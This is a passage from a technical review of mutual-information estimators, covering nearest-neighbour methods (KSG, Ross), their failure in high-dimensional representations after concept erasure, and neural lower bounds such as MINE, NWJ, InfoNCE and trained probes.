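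Ĥ(X) = ψ(N) − ψ(k) + ln c + (d/N) Σ ln εᵢ,

where εᵢ is the diameter of the ball around point i and c is the volume of a ball of diameter 1. Constant density is the only approximation, so the method's systematic error depends on how much the density varies within a ball.

Kraskov and colleagues explain that estimating H(X), H(Y) and H(X,Y) separately and combining them works badly for the mutual information of two continuous variables X and Y. A point's k-th neighbor is farther away in the joint space than in X or Y alone, so the three estimates average the density over balls of different sizes, and their errors don't cancel.

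Their solution, known as the KSG estimator after their initials, uses one distance for all three:

1. Measure the distance between two pairs (x, y) as the larger of the distance in X and the distance in Y.
2. For each point, find the distance r to its k-th nearest neighbor in the joint space.
3. Count the other points closer than r in X alone, nₓ, and in Y alone, n_y.
4. Average over the points: Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩.

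All three entropies now use the same r, so the volume terms cancel and only counts remain. On correlated Gaussians, Kraskov and colleagues found that, except in very large samples, systematic errors were about ten times smaller than those of the best earlier method, which used adaptive bins. They recommend k between 2 and 4, because a small k keeps the balls small and a larger k reduces random error. For a test of independence, they allow k as large as half the sample size. Such a large k is risky after an erasure, because large balls average away any remaining differences between the classes at scales smaller than the ball.

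*Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) described the theoretical properties of KSG as unknown. In *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures*, Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2017) report that later work proved KSG consistent, meaning that its estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows.

### A discrete label

KSG needs a distance between labels, and coding the classes as numbers can force the estimate to zero. Suppose a researcher codes female as 0 and male as 1 and applies KSG to 768-dimensional vectors that all lie more than 1 apart, as they do in the equal-mean example. The joint distance is the larger of the vector distance and the label distance, so it always equals the vector distance, and the labels don't affect which points are neighbors. Then nₓ is k − 1, the count for the label is N − 1, and the formula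 gives ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ψ(k) − ψ(N) = 0, however the vectors relate to the labels.

Treating different labels as infinitely far apart avoids this. The k nearest neighbors then all come from the point's own class, and the formula becomes the one that Ross derived for a discrete label:

Î = average over points of ψ(N) − ψ(N_z) + ψ(k) − ψ(m).

N_z is the number of points in a given point's class, and m is the number of other points, from any class, that are no farther from it than its k-th nearest neighbour within its class. The count m includes that neighbour.

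The ball contains a fraction k/N_z of the class and a fraction m/N of the whole sample. Their ratio estimates p(x|z)/p(x), whose average logarithm is the mutual information. If the classes are far apart, the ball contains no points from other classes, so m equals k and the estimate is close to H(Z).

Ten made-up points on a line are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Class | Values |
|---|---|
| Female | 1.0, 1.4, 2.1, 2.9, 4.0 |
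| Male | 2.5, 3.3, 3.8, 4.6, 5.2 |

Take the female point at 2.1, with k = 2. Its nearest female neighbors are at 1.4 and 2.9, so the ball has radius 0.8 and runs from 1.3 to 2.9. Besides the point itself, it contains 1.4, 2.5 and 2.9, which makes m = 3. With N = 10 and N_z = 5, the point contributes

ψ(10) − ψ(5) + ψ(2) − ψ(3) = 2.252 − 1.506 + 0.423 − 0.923 = 0.246 nats.

The female point at 4.0 lies among the males. Its ball has to extend to 2.1 and contains seven other points, so the point contributes −0.704 nats. The average over all ten points is 0.10 nats.

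If X and Z are independent, the expected value of Ross's estimate is exactly zero in any dimension, provided that every class has more than k members. This follows from the result about balls above. Counting within the class, the expected log-probability inside the ball is ψ(k) − ψ(N_z). Counting in the whole sample, it is the average of ψ(m) − ψ(N). Under independence, both expressions refer to the same ball and the same distribution, so they are equal and the estimate averages zero. Kraskov and colleagues had conjectured a similar result for KSG from simulations. Binning lacks this property, as the 0.05 nats in the earlier example showed. However, an average near zero doesn't imply independence, and in high dimensions the estimate can be far too low.

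### Ross's comparison with binning

Ross tested the estimator against binning on distributions with known mutual information. The label had three classes, and X was a single number that followed either a square wave or a Gaussian within each class. For each distribution, Ross drew 100 data sets of 400 points and 100 of 10,000 points. The bins varied in width so that each held the same number of points.

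Nearest neighbors gave good estimates at any small k, and k = 3 worked well throughout. The binned estimate depended on the number of points per bin. It equaled the label entropy with one point per bin and was zero with all points in one bin, so some size in between had to give the right answer. In the samples of 10,000 points, the best size was about 100 points per bin for the square wave and about 600 for the Gaussian. A user could not have chosen the best size from the class frequencies or the sample size, because both were the same in the two cases. No single bin size was more accurate than nearest neighbors on both distributions.

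This is good evidence for using nearest neighbors instead of bins when X is a single number. Ross also wrote a version for vectors, but checked only that it agreed with the one-dimensional version.

### Representations with repeated values

The derivation of these estimators assumes that X has a density, which rules out repeated values. Real representations can break this assumption. A ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero for many inputs and a continuous range of values for the rest, and an eraser may send many vectors to the same point. Rounding to a few digits also creates ties. To break ties, Kraskov and colleagues suggest adding noise of about 10⁻¹⁰ to the data.

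Gao and colleagues designed an estimator for such mixtures. Entropy isn't well defined for a variable that is partly discrete and partly continuous, so they estimate the ratio of the joint distribution to the product of the two separate ones, which exists in all these cases. The method starts like KSG, by finding the distance ρ to the k-th nearest neighbor in the joint space. If ρ is zero, the point has at least k exact copies, and the method replaces k with the number of copies, k̃. Otherwise k̃ equals k. It then counts the other points within ρ in each variable, including those at exactly ρ, and averages

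ψ(k̃) + ln N − ln(nₓ + 1) − ln(n_y + 1).

They proved that the estimate converges to the true value if k grows with the sample size, but slowly enough, and only finitely many points have positive probability. In a simulation that mixed a correlated Gaussian with four repeated points, theirs was the only method tested whose error kept falling as the sample grew. KSG with added noise and two kinds of binning did worse.

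Another of their tests, closer to the case of a concept label, used five equally likely classes, numbered 0 to 4, and a continuous variable uniformly distributed over an interval of length 2 starting at the class number. The true value is 1.05 nats, and the new estimator again had the smallest error. When they combined two or three independent copies of this setup, fixed binning had a very large error because the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. With three copies, KSG with added noise had a smaller error than the new estimator, but its result changed a lot when the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.5 to 0.7.

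Gao and colleagues note that with a discrete label and enough data, their method reduces to Ross's. The match is only approximate at small k, because their formula uses logarithms where Ross's uses digammas. If the classes are completely separate and k = 3, their estimate is lower than Ross's by ln 4 − ψ(3), or 0.46 nats, which is two-thirds of the entropy of an even binary label. At k = 100 the gap is 0.015 nats. Their method also uses a numerical distance between labels, so different labels need to be farther apart than the vectors are.

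### What scikit-learn calculates

Many researchers will meet Ross's estimator through *mutual_info_classif*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn. It uses three neighbors by default, and its documentation recommends it for *univariate* feature selection, or judging one input variable at a time. The library's tests, in Debian's *test_mutual_info.py*, pass it three features and check the order of the three scores it returns. Given a 768-dimensional representation, the function returns 768 scores, one per coordinate, and no estimate for the whole vector.

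In the equal-mean example, each coordinate carries about 0.002 nats, so every score would be near zero although the vector carries 0.597 nats. Adding the scores would overestimate the vector's information, because the coordinates carry overlapping information about the label. Even without estimation error, the sum would be more than 1.5 nats, over twice the label's entropy.

The function also replaces negative estimates with zero. In version 1.4.2, Debian's *_mutual_info.py* computes Ross's formula using digammas, then has the line "return max(0, mi)". Mutual information can't be negative, but clipping the estimates means that independent data no longer give zero on average. If the unclipped estimates for an independent coordinate vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, the clipped scores average about 0.004 nats. Over 768 such coordinates, they add up to about 3 nats, although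 the true total is zero.

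## Why nearest-neighbour estimates fail in high dimensions

KSG and Ross's estimator both treat the density as constant inside the ball that reaches a point's k-th neighbor. With thousands of points on a line, the ball is tiny, so this approximation causes little error. In Ross's one-dimensional tests, the error was generally insignificant except in very small data sets. In 768 dimensions, the ball is never small, and the error can exceed the label's entropy.

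### Distances in 768 dimensions

Chen (2026), in *Dimension Changes the Scale-Signal Channel in Nearest-Neighbor Two-Sample Testing*, gives the exact distribution of distances between Gaussian vectors. Fix a vector x and draw y from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance σ²I. Then ‖x − y‖²/σ² follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, and the squared distance has

mean ‖x‖² + dσ² and variance 2dσ⁴ + 4σ²‖x‖².

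For a standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions, a typical vector x has a squared length of 768. Its squared distance to another vector averages 1,536, with a standard deviation of 68. Among 5,000 vectors, the third nearest to x lies at a squared distance of about 1,320, or a distance of 36.3, compared with 39.2 for an average vector. The nearest neighbours are therefore almost as far from x as most other vectors are.

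The vector x is only 27.7 from the origin, so a ball of radius 36.3 around x contains the origin. The density at the origin is e³⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁶⁷, times the density at x. An estimator that treats the density as constant inside this ball ignores almost all of its variation.

More data barely shrink the ball. Chen proves that if d and ln N grow in a fixed ratio, the squared distance to the nearest neighbor, divided by d, approaches s + s², where s is the number between 0 and 1 that solves

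½(s² − s − ln s) = (ln N)/d.

An average vector corresponds to s = 1 and a value of 2. For the nearest neighbour to be half as far away as an average vector, the value must fall to 0.5, which by this formula takes about 10¹²⁹ vectors. Chen also shows that the nearest neighbour tends to be shorter than an average vector, because vectors near the centre are closer to everything. This matters when vectors in different classes differ in length.

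### How slowly the bias shrinks

Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016), in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, proved that KSG is consistent and bounded how fast its error falls. For a version of KSG that ignores points whose neighbors are too far away, and up to logarithmic factors, they showed that

- the bias is at most of order N^(−1/(dₓ + d_y)), where dₓ and d_y are the dimensions of the two variables;
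- the variance is at most of order 1/N.

If the bias falls at the stated rate, halving it takes 2^(dₓ + d_y) times as many samples. That factor is 4 when both variables are one-dimensional and 1,024 when their dimensions total ten. The theorem requires both variables to be continuous, which a class label is not. But the label adds no continuous dimension, so 768 is a reasonable exponent for a BERT vector, which makes the factor 2⁷⁶⁸, or about 10²³¹.

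Quadrupling the number of samples halves the standard deviation of the estimate in any dimension. In high dimensions, repeated estimates can therefore agree closely with one another even when they are all far from the true mutual information.

The rate is an upper bound and holds only for a narrow class of densities. Zhao and Lai (2018), in *Analysis of KNN Information Estimators for Smooth Distributions*, point out that its assumptions require the density to have bounded support and to stay above some positive value there, which excludes Gaussians. For densities that are smooth everywhere and have light tails, they bound the bias of a truncated nearest-neighbor entropy estimator by order N^(−2/(d + 2)) ln N. Ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound in 768 dimensions takes 2³⁸⁵ (about 10¹¹⁶) times as many samples, which is far fewer than the earlier rate requires but still impractical.

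Other entropy estimators have the same problem unless they make stronger assumptions. Gao, Oh and Viswanath also show that if the density is known only to have bounded second derivatives, every entropy estimator has a worst-case error of at least order N^(−8/(d + 8)). At that rate, halving the error in 768 dimensions still takes 2⁹⁷ (about 10²⁹) times as many samples. This bound applies to the entropy of a continuous variable, not to its mutual information with a label, so it rules out estimating each class's entropy accurately and subtracting, but not estimating mutual information without entropies.

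All these rates also apply to a fixed dimension and a sample that grows without limit. We can infer little from them about 10,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, where the bias may not have started to shrink.

### Strong dependence and the label's ceiling

A different result sounds just as discouraging but matters much less for concept labels. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* proves that KSG needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the true mutual information. For two continuous variables, an estimate within ε of the truth requires

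N ≥ C exp(I − ε) + 1, where C = e^(−(k−1)/k).

Nearest-neighbour estimates fail because their formula has a maximum. Each neighbour count is at least k, so with N samples the estimate can't exceed roughly ln N, whatever the data. With k = 3, estimating 10 nats to within 0.1 takes at least about 10,000 samples, and estimating 20 nats takes more than 200 million.

A label can't create this difficulty, because its mutual information with anything is at most ln K. That limits exp(I) to 2 for gender and 28 for 28 occupations. When the classes are completely separate, Ross's formula also returns about H(Z), its ceiling, from an ordinary sample. *Efficient Estimation* notes that the bound isn't very troubling for someone who only wants to tell dependence from independence. But it traces the problem to the assumption that density is constant within the ball, and using a label doesn't make that assumption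 more accurate.

### Ross's estimator on the equal-mean example

The equal-mean example shows how badly the assumption can fail. Its classes have covariances I and 1.2 I, and the mutual information between the vector and the label is 0.597 nats. Suppose a researcher draws 5,000 vectors from each class and applies Ross's estimator with k = 3. The figures below are calculated directly from Chen's distance formula and are not a published result.

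The squared distances from a typical vector in each class, with their standard deviations, are:

| From a typical vector in the | To the narrow class | To the wide class |
|---|---|---|
| narrow class (‖x‖² = 768) | 1,536 ± 68 | 1,690 ± 77 |
| wide class (‖x‖² = 921.6) | 1,690 ± 72 | 1,843 ± 81 |

Vectors in the narrow class are shorter, so they are closer to everything, including the vectors in the wide class. With these sample sizes and k = 3, each point contributes 1.616 − ψ(m) nats in Ross's formula, where m is the number of points from either class within the distance to the point's third-nearest neighbor in its own class.

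For a point in the narrow class, the ball has a squared radius of about 1,320. A vector from the wide class falls inside it with probability below one in a million, so m is almost always 3. The point then contributes 0.693 nats, close to the correct average of about 0.6.

For a point in the wide class, the ball has to extend to a squared radius of about 1,586 to take in three wide-class neighbors. About 7.4% of the narrow class is closer than that, or some 370 vectors. So m is about 370, ψ(m) is about 5.91, and the contribution is

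1.616 − 5.91 ≈ −4.3 nats.

Averaging over the lengths of the vectors and the random size of the ball barely changes this. The estimate for the whole sample is the mean of 0.69 and −4.3, or about −1.8 nats. If the software replaces negative estimates with zero, the result is the same as for a perfect erasure.

Collecting more data makes the estimate worse:

| Sample size | Narrow class | Wide class | Estimate | Estimate after clipping |
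|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.69 | −3.2 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | −4.3 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.69 | −5.2 | −2.3 | 0 |

The estimator is consistent, so the trend must eventually reverse. But until the sample reaches roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ vectors, the ball around a typical wide-class vector contains more narrow-class vectors than wide-class ones.

Binning errs in the opposite direction on the same vectors. It returns the full label entropy of 0.693 nats, which is close to the true mutual information only by coincidence.

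A nearest-neighbour probe would fail too. The three nearest neighbours of almost every vector, in either class, belong to the narrow class. The probe would therefore predict "narrow" nearly every time and be right half the time, although the best possible classifier is right 96.3% of the time.

### What a negative estimate reveals

Clipping negative estimates to zero can discard evidence that the classes differ. Ross's unclipped estimate averages zero under independence, so an estimate of −1.8 nats suggests that the classes differ, unless chance alone produces values that far from zero. Shuffling the labels many times and recomputing the estimate each time would show how much it varies by chance.

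Chen studies the same effect in tests of whether two samples come from the same distribution. A common test counts how many points have a nearest neighbor from their own sample. In the equal-mean example, nearly all points in the narrow class do, and almost none in the wide class do. The overall share is about 50%, as it would be under independence, so the test fails to detect the difference between the classes. Chen proves that in high dimensions a small difference in scale pushes the two classes' shares in opposite directions, and that a test based on the difference between the shares detects it when one based on their sum doesn't.

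*Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) describes an earlier test by Mondal and colleagues that compares each sample's share separately with its expected value. Either approach would detect the difference between the classes in the equal-mean example. Randomly shuffling the labels lets such a test limit false alarms at any sample size. The test can show that information remains but can't show that none does, because the classes may differ in a way that doesn't affect which points are neighbors.

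### Uninformative dimensions

Negative estimates at least give a warning. When the classes differ in their means, the estimate can instead sink quietly toward zero.

Carrara and Ernst (2023), in *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search to Calculate Mutual Information in High Dimensions*, measured this with KSG and a binary label. One data set had two five-dimensional Gaussian classes whose centers were one unit apart in every coordinate. The other came from simulated particle collisions, described by 18 variables, in which the label recorded whether the event involved supersymmetric particles. They then added noise variables, made by copying an existing variable and shuffling its values across the sample. These carry no information, so the true mutual information stayed the same. KSG's estimates, in bits, did not:

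| Noise variables added | Gaussian classes | Particle collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.566 | 0.359 |
| 6 | 0.556 | 0.293 |
| 12 | 0.520 | 0.250 |
| 25 | 0.442 | 0.191 |
| 50 | 0.340 | 0.115 |
| 100 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

With 100 noise variables, KSG underestimated the mutual information by 60% in the Gaussian data and by about 80% in the collision data. The noise dominates the distances between points, so a point's nearest neighbours are no longer the points that resemble it in the informative variables.

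An erased representation probably has the same structure on a larger scale. If the information left after LEACE lies in a few directions, hundreds of uninformative ones can keep a nearest-neighbor estimator from detecting it. A fall in the estimate after erasure is also hard to interpret, because the same number of uninformative dimensions masks a weak signal more easily than a strong one.

### Searching for the informative variables

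Carrara and Ernst try to exclude the noise variables by searching for the subset of variables that gives the highest estimate, because in their experience KSG underestimates far more often than it overestimates. With n variables there are 2ⁿ subsets, too many to try, so they use Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that mostly explores choices that have scored well so far. It recovered 0.561 of the 0.566 bits on the Gaussian data with 100 noise variables, and 0.356 of about 0.362 on the collision data.

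The search took nearly a day at about 200 dimensions, and Carrara and Ernst consider thousands of dimensions out of reach. The search also depends on the informative variables being few and already separate. Rotating the vectors preserves the mutual information but can spread one informative direction over every coordinate, so that no small subset contains it. In the equal-mean example, each coordinate carries about 0.002 nats, so any 20 of them carry at most about 0.04. A low maximum may therefore mean that the information is spread out rather than absent.

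### Correcting the shape of the ball

*Efficient Estimation* proposes a *local non-uniformity correction*. KSG assumes that the density is uniform in the box around a point's k nearest neighbors. If the two variables are strongly related, the points lie along a thin diagonal strip, so most of the box is empty. The correction uses principal component analysis to fit a smaller, rotated box to the neighbors. If the ratio of the new volume to the old one is below a threshold, the correction subtracts the logarithm of that ratio from the point's contribution to the estimate. With 5,000 samples in two dimensions, the corrected estimator was more accurate than KSG for nearly deterministic relationships.

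The method doesn't work in 768 dimensions. Three neighbors span at most three directions from a point, so the rotated box has zero volume and the correction is infinite. Avoiding this requires at least 768 neighbors, which makes the ball even larger. Carrara and Ernst add that the correction counts redundant variables as new information. Appending a function of X to X leaves the true mutual information unchanged but raises the corrected estimate.

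The correction also addresses the wrong defect for the equal-mean example. Both classes in that example are perfectly round, and the density varies with distance from the origin, not along a strip. Because the correction only raises the estimate, a result near zero would be somewhat more informative after correction than before, but the correction is not guaranteed to be large enough.

### Distances along a manifold

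Marx and Fischer (2021), in *Estimating Mutual Information via Geodesic kNN*, assume that the relevant variation in high-dimensional data lies on a surface of much lower dimension (the *manifold assumption*). They model X as an invertible function of a few shared variables and some independent noise, and prove that the mutual information then depends only on the shared variables. If an estimator measured distances between those variables, its bias would depend on their number, perhaps 5, instead of on all 768 dimensions.

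Their method, G-KSG, tries to recover such distances with a forest of decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the data along random projections that use only a few coordinates. Two points count as close if they end up in the same leaf in many trees. G-KSG then applies the KSG formula to these distances. Marx and Fischer report good estimates in high-dimensional tests where other methods failed. Carrara and Ernst agree that it improves on KSG when there are many noise variables, though it usually still underestimates mutual information.

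The equal-mean example fits the model surprisingly well, because all the information about the label is in one number, the vector's squared length, which is independent of its direction. But there is little reason to expect the forest to recover that number, since the trees split on sparse linear projections and the squared length depends equally on all 768 coordinates. This is the central difficulty after an erasure, because the eraser has already removed the signal that was easiest to find. A manifold that fits the rest of the data may still miss what remains of the concept.

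### Transforming, reducing and subsampling

Holmes and Nemenman (2019), in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data*, accept that no estimator works for every distribution and offer ways to notice when KSG fails. Their main check looks for drift:

1. Split the data into two, three and up to ten equal parts that don't overlap.
2. Estimate the mutual information in each part.
3. Use the spread among the parts to work out the standard deviation for the full sample, which falls as 1/√N.
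4. Compare the average estimates at different sample sizes. A drift much larger than the standard deviation indicates bias.
5. Repeat for several values of k, and choose one that shows no drift and has a small standard deviation.

They recommend checking that the estimate is stable over about a tenfold range of sample sizes. They also warn against the bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement, because KSG treats the repeated points as very fine structure. In their test with 200 points and a true value of 0.32 bits, the bootstrap estimates averaged 1.32 bits.

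The check works on the equal-mean example if negative estimates aren't clipped to zero. The unclipped estimates drift clearly, from about −1.3 nats at 1,000 vectors to −1.8 at 10,000. Clipped estimates are zero at both sizes, so a badly biased estimator passes the check.

When KSG is biased, Holmes and Nemenman suggest transforming each coordinate by rank so that it follows a standard Gaussian. This leaves the mutual information unchanged, and in their tests it removed a severe negative bias on skewed, heavy-tailed data. It would do almost nothing in the equal-mean example, because each coordinate there is already close to Gaussian.

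The last resort for nearest-neighbour estimators is to reduce the number of dimensions. The bias falls quickly, but by the data-processing inequality the reduced vector may carry less information than the original. Reducing each vector to its squared length would let Ross's estimator recover the full 0.597 nats, while keeping only ten coordinates would leave at most about 0.02. So a positive estimate can show that information about the label remains, but an estimate near zero applies only to the reduced vector.

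An estimate can be stable at every sample size and every k and still miss all the information. Suppose the vectors follow a standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions, and the label records whether the first digit after the decimal point is odd or even in the vector's component along a fixed, unknown direction. The vector determines the label, so the mutual information is about 0.693 nats. But neighboring vectors differ along that direction by around one unit, and each digit covers an interval of only 0.1, so their labels are almost unrelated. Ross's estimator would average about zero at any feasible sample size, and it would show no drift or suspicious negative values.

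## Neural lower bounds: MINE, NWJ, InfoNCE and the trained probe

Nearest-neighbor estimators weight every coordinate of a vector equally, so hundreds of uninformative coordinates can mask a few informative ones. A neural network can instead learn which features of the vector predict the label. Neural estimators train a network to maximize a quantity that provably never exceeds I(X;Z), so the result is a lower bound.

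*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair et al., 2019) derives the main bounds of this kind in a single framework. Researchers designed most of them for pairs of high-dimensional variables, such as two views of an image. A concept label is a much easier case, where an ordinary probe does at least as well as the more elaborate methods.

### Barber–Agakov: the trained probe

The Barber–Agakov bound replaces an unknown conditional distribution with a learned one. In its usual form, the learned distribution is q(x|z) and the bound is E[ln q(x|z)] + h(X), where h(X) is the entropy of the continuous variable X. This form is awkward for representations, because h(X) is usually unknown and q(x|z) has to model a vector of hundreds of numbers. Swapping the roles of X and Z removes both difficulties:

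I(X;Z) ≥ H(Z) + E[ln q(z|x)].

Now q(z|x) is a probe, and this is the cross-entropy bound of Pimentel and colleagues. The best possible q is p(z|x) itself.

The training loop is that of any classifier:

1. Draw a batch of vectors with their labels.
2. Compute ln q(z|x) for each true label.
3. Change the network's weights in the direction that raises the average.
4. Stop when the average on a separate validation set no longer improves, and compute the bound on a third set of examples.

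The other three methods change what happens in the first two steps.

### Donsker–Varadhan and MINE

These methods use a *critic*, a trained function f(x,z) that scores how well a vector and a label belong together. Training contrasts real pairs with shuffled pairs, which combine a vector with the label of some other example. Real pairs follow p(x,z), and shuffled pairs follow p(x)p(z). The Donsker–Varadhan bound is

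I(X;Z) ≥ E_real[f] − ln E_shuffled[eᶠ].

Reweighting the shuffled pairs with the critic gives the distribution q(x,z) = p(x)p(z)eᶠ/E_shuffled[eᶠ]. The inequality holds because its left side minus its right side is the divergence of p(x,z) from q(x,z), which cannot be negative. This divergence is zero when f(x,z) = ln[p(z|x)/p(z)] plus any constant.

Belghazi and colleagues introduced mutual information neural estimation (MINE) in 2018 to maximize this bound. Each step draws a batch, shuffles the labels to make the second set of pairs, and updates the critic to increase the difference between the two terms. The logarithm of a batch average gives biased gradients, so MINE divides by a moving average of eᶠ over recent batches. Poole and colleagues showed that this correction, originally a heuristic, gives exactly the gradients of another valid lower bound.

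MINE's estimate is the Donsker–Varadhan formula with sample averages in place of expectations. The logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, so subtracting it makes the estimate too high. Poole and colleagues therefore describe the estimate as neither an upper nor a lower bound.

For example, suppose the vector determines an evenly split binary label, so the mutual information is 0.693 nats. The critic scores matching pairs 10 and mismatched pairs −10, and the exact bound for these scores is also 0.693 nats. Each batch contains five examples of each class. In one out of 252 shuffles, every vector receives a label of the wrong class, and the estimate for that batch is 20 nats. The average over all shuffles is 0.83 nats, which is more than the entropy of the label. A critic with scores of 100 and −100 raises the average to 1.54 nats.

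### NWJ

The NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, avoids the logarithm. Since ln u is at most u/e for every positive u,

I(X;Z) ≥ E_real[f] − e⁻¹ E_shuffled[eᶠ].

Both terms are now plain averages, so for a fixed critic, estimates from fresh samples equal the bound on average. But the bound is never higher than the Donsker–Varadhan bound for the same critic, and the two are equal only if eᶠ averages e over shuffled pairs. The best critic is 1 + ln[p(z|x)/p(z)], with no free additive constant.

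The NWJ training loop is the same as MINE's, without the moving average. Poole and colleagues found that the exponential can make training unstable. They had more success training the critic as a classifier that distinguishes real pairs from shuffled ones, then converting its scores into an NWJ estimate. The lower-bound guarantee still applies, because the NWJ bound holds for any critic, however it was trained.

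### InfoNCE

InfoNCE comes from contrastive predictive coding, a 2018 method for learning representations. Given a batch of B real pairs, it scores every vector against every label in the batch:

I(X;Z) ≥ E[ (1/B) Σᵢ ln ( e^f(xᵢ,zᵢ) / ((1/B) Σⱼ e^f(xᵢ,zⱼ)) ) ].

Each training step computes this B × B grid of scores, turns each row into probabilities, and raises the probability of the true partner of that row's vector. The best critic is ln[p(z|x)/p(z)] plus any function of x, because adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change the row's probabilities.

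Poole and colleagues proved that InfoNCE is a lower bound on mutual information by applying NWJ to a critic that takes the whole batch as input. They set that critic to 1 plus the logarithm in the InfoNCE formula. By symmetry, the shuffled term then averages exactly 1, which cancels the added 1 and leaves InfoNCE.

The true partner's score also appears in the denominator, so the ratio can't exceed the batch size B. The InfoNCE estimate is therefore at most ln B, or 4.16 nats for a batch of 64, however large the true mutual information is.

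### The comparison on Gaussians

Poole and colleagues tested the bounds on correlated 20-dimensional Gaussian variables, where the true mutual information is known. They used batches of 64 and raised the correlation in steps during training. NWJ's estimates were roughly right but varied widely, while InfoNCE's were stable but leveled off at the logarithm of the batch size. With the optimal critic, NWJ was unbiased, but its variance was high when the mutual information was large and the batch small. InfoNCE's bias grew with the mutual information.

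NWJ's variance comes from the exponential in its second term. With the best critic, this term averages the ratio p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)) over shuffled pairs. The ratio has mean 1 and a variance of at least e^I − 1, where I is the true mutual information in nats. When I is 10 nats, the average over 64 shuffled pairs has a standard deviation of more than 18 nats. InfoNCE on the same batch would be at least 5.8 nats too low.

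A harder version of the test mixed one variable's coordinates and cubed the results, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. The best estimates there came from a new family of bounds between NWJ and InfoNCE. Its parameter α controls the tradeoff between bias and variance, and its estimates cannot exceed ln(B/α). No method had both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was large and the batch was small.

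These results shaped the reputation of neural estimators, but they have little bearing on concept labels. For a label with K classes, the variance of the ratio is at most K − 1. For a two-class gender label, the second term of NWJ therefore has a standard deviation of at most 0.125 nats when computed with the best critic on 64 shuffled pairs. The mutual information is at most 0.693 nats, far below InfoNCE's cap.

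### The 2025 correction to InfoNCE

Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) show in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that the highest possible value of InfoNCE is a Jensen–Shannon divergence across the B positions that the genuine partner could occupy in a batch. For dependent variables and any finite batch, this divergence is strictly less than the mutual information, so a larger cap doesn't make the two equal.

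But Ryu and colleagues get the size of the shortfall wrong. For a true value of 2 bits, they calculate that InfoNCE can reach at most 1.19 bits with a batch of 4 and 1.93 bits with a batch of 64. Four equally likely classes that the vector determines perfectly also carry 2 bits, and in that case InfoNCE can reach 1.32 bits with a batch of 4, which is above their limit. Their proof applies Jensen's inequality to the logarithm in the wrong direction. The result that InfoNCE falls short doesn't rely on that step.

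Their second point concerns the critic, which InfoNCE trains to pick a vector's true partner out of B candidates. Multiplying all the candidates' scores eᶠ by the same factor doesn't change which one scores highest, so the critic learns the ratio p(x,z)/(p(x)p(z)) only up to an unknown factor, which can differ from vector to vector. Averaging the critic's scores over real pairs therefore doesn't estimate the mutual information.

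*InfoNCE-anchor* fixes the factor by adding an *anchor* class, the possibility that none of the candidates is genuine. Writing rᵢ for the score eᶠ of candidate i, the classifier assigns

- probability rᵢ/(ν + Σⱼ rⱼ) to candidate i;
- probability ν/(ν + Σⱼ rⱼ) to "none of them".

The constant ν sets how common the anchor class is relative to each candidate. Doubling every score would now make "none of them" less likely, so the critic's scale is no longer arbitrary. Ryu and colleagues prove that the best r equals p(x,z)/(p(x)p(z)). The mutual information estimate is the average of ln r over real pairs.

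The tests used Gaussians, images of handwritten digits and BERT vectors of film reviews, with true values from 2 to 10 bits. InfoNCE-anchor was closest to the truth overall. A version with one candidate instead of many did about as well on the Gaussians but worse on the images and text. The scores for individual pairs also helped predict which proteins interact. InfoNCE-anchor had an AUROC of 0.80 for one type of protein pair and 0.97 for another, against 0.77 and 0.95 for the single-candidate version. The anchor didn't improve the representations that a network learns from the objective, which suggests that good representations don't depend on accurate estimates of mutual information.

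InfoNCE-anchor gains accuracy, but it gives a point estimate rather than a guaranteed lower bound. If ln r is 0.1 nats too high for every pair, the estimate is also 0.1 nats too high, and nothing in the calculation shows the error.

### With a label, every critic is a probe

When Z has K classes with known frequencies p(z), there is no need to shuffle labels. For each vector x, the average of eᶠ over labels is a sum of K terms:

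N(x) = Σ p(z) e^f(x,z), summed over the K classes.

Dividing by this sum turns any critic into a probe:

q(z|x) = p(z) e^f(x,z) / N(x).

This is an ordinary softmax classifier whose score for class z is f(x,z) + ln p(z). Since ln p(z) averages −H(Z), the probe's Barber–Agakov bound simplifies to

H(Z) + E[ln q(z|x)] = E_real[f] − E[ln N(x)].

The Donsker–Varadhan bound for the same critic is

E_real[f] − ln E[N(x)].

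The two differ only in the order of the logarithm and the average. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality E[ln N(x)] is at most ln E[N(x)], and the probe subtracts the smaller number. Together with the inequality behind NWJ, this gives

NWJ ≤ Donsker–Varadhan ≤ probe ≤ I(X;Z).

The ordering holds for every critic. Someone who has trained a critic with MINE can convert it into a probe without further training and get a bound that is at least as high. The Donsker–Varadhan bound matches the probe's bound only if N(x) is the same for almost every vector x. A MINE critic therefore has to learn the right overall scale for each x, which the probe's softmax supplies automatically.

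The difference can be enormous. In the equal-mean example, with covariances I and 1.2 I, the log-odds of the second class are ‖x‖²/12 − 70.01. A natural critic gives this score to the second class and zero to the first. By direct calculation, the exact values of the four bounds for this one critic are:

| Bound | Value in nats |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.597 |
| InfoNCE, batch of 64 | 0.59 |
| Donsker–Varadhan | −10.9 |
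| NWJ | about −590,000 |

The probe recovers the full 0.597 nats from the critic. The other two bounds collapse because eᶠ is huge for long vectors. Further training would fix the critic, but only by teaching it to subtract a function of x that is irrelevant to the label.

Even with its own best critic, NWJ is noisier than the probe. On 1,000 real and 1,000 shuffled pairs from this example, its estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.03 nats, compared with about 0.01 for the probe on the same real pairs. Summing over the classes instead of shuffling removes the extra noise, because with the best critic the sum is the same for every vector.

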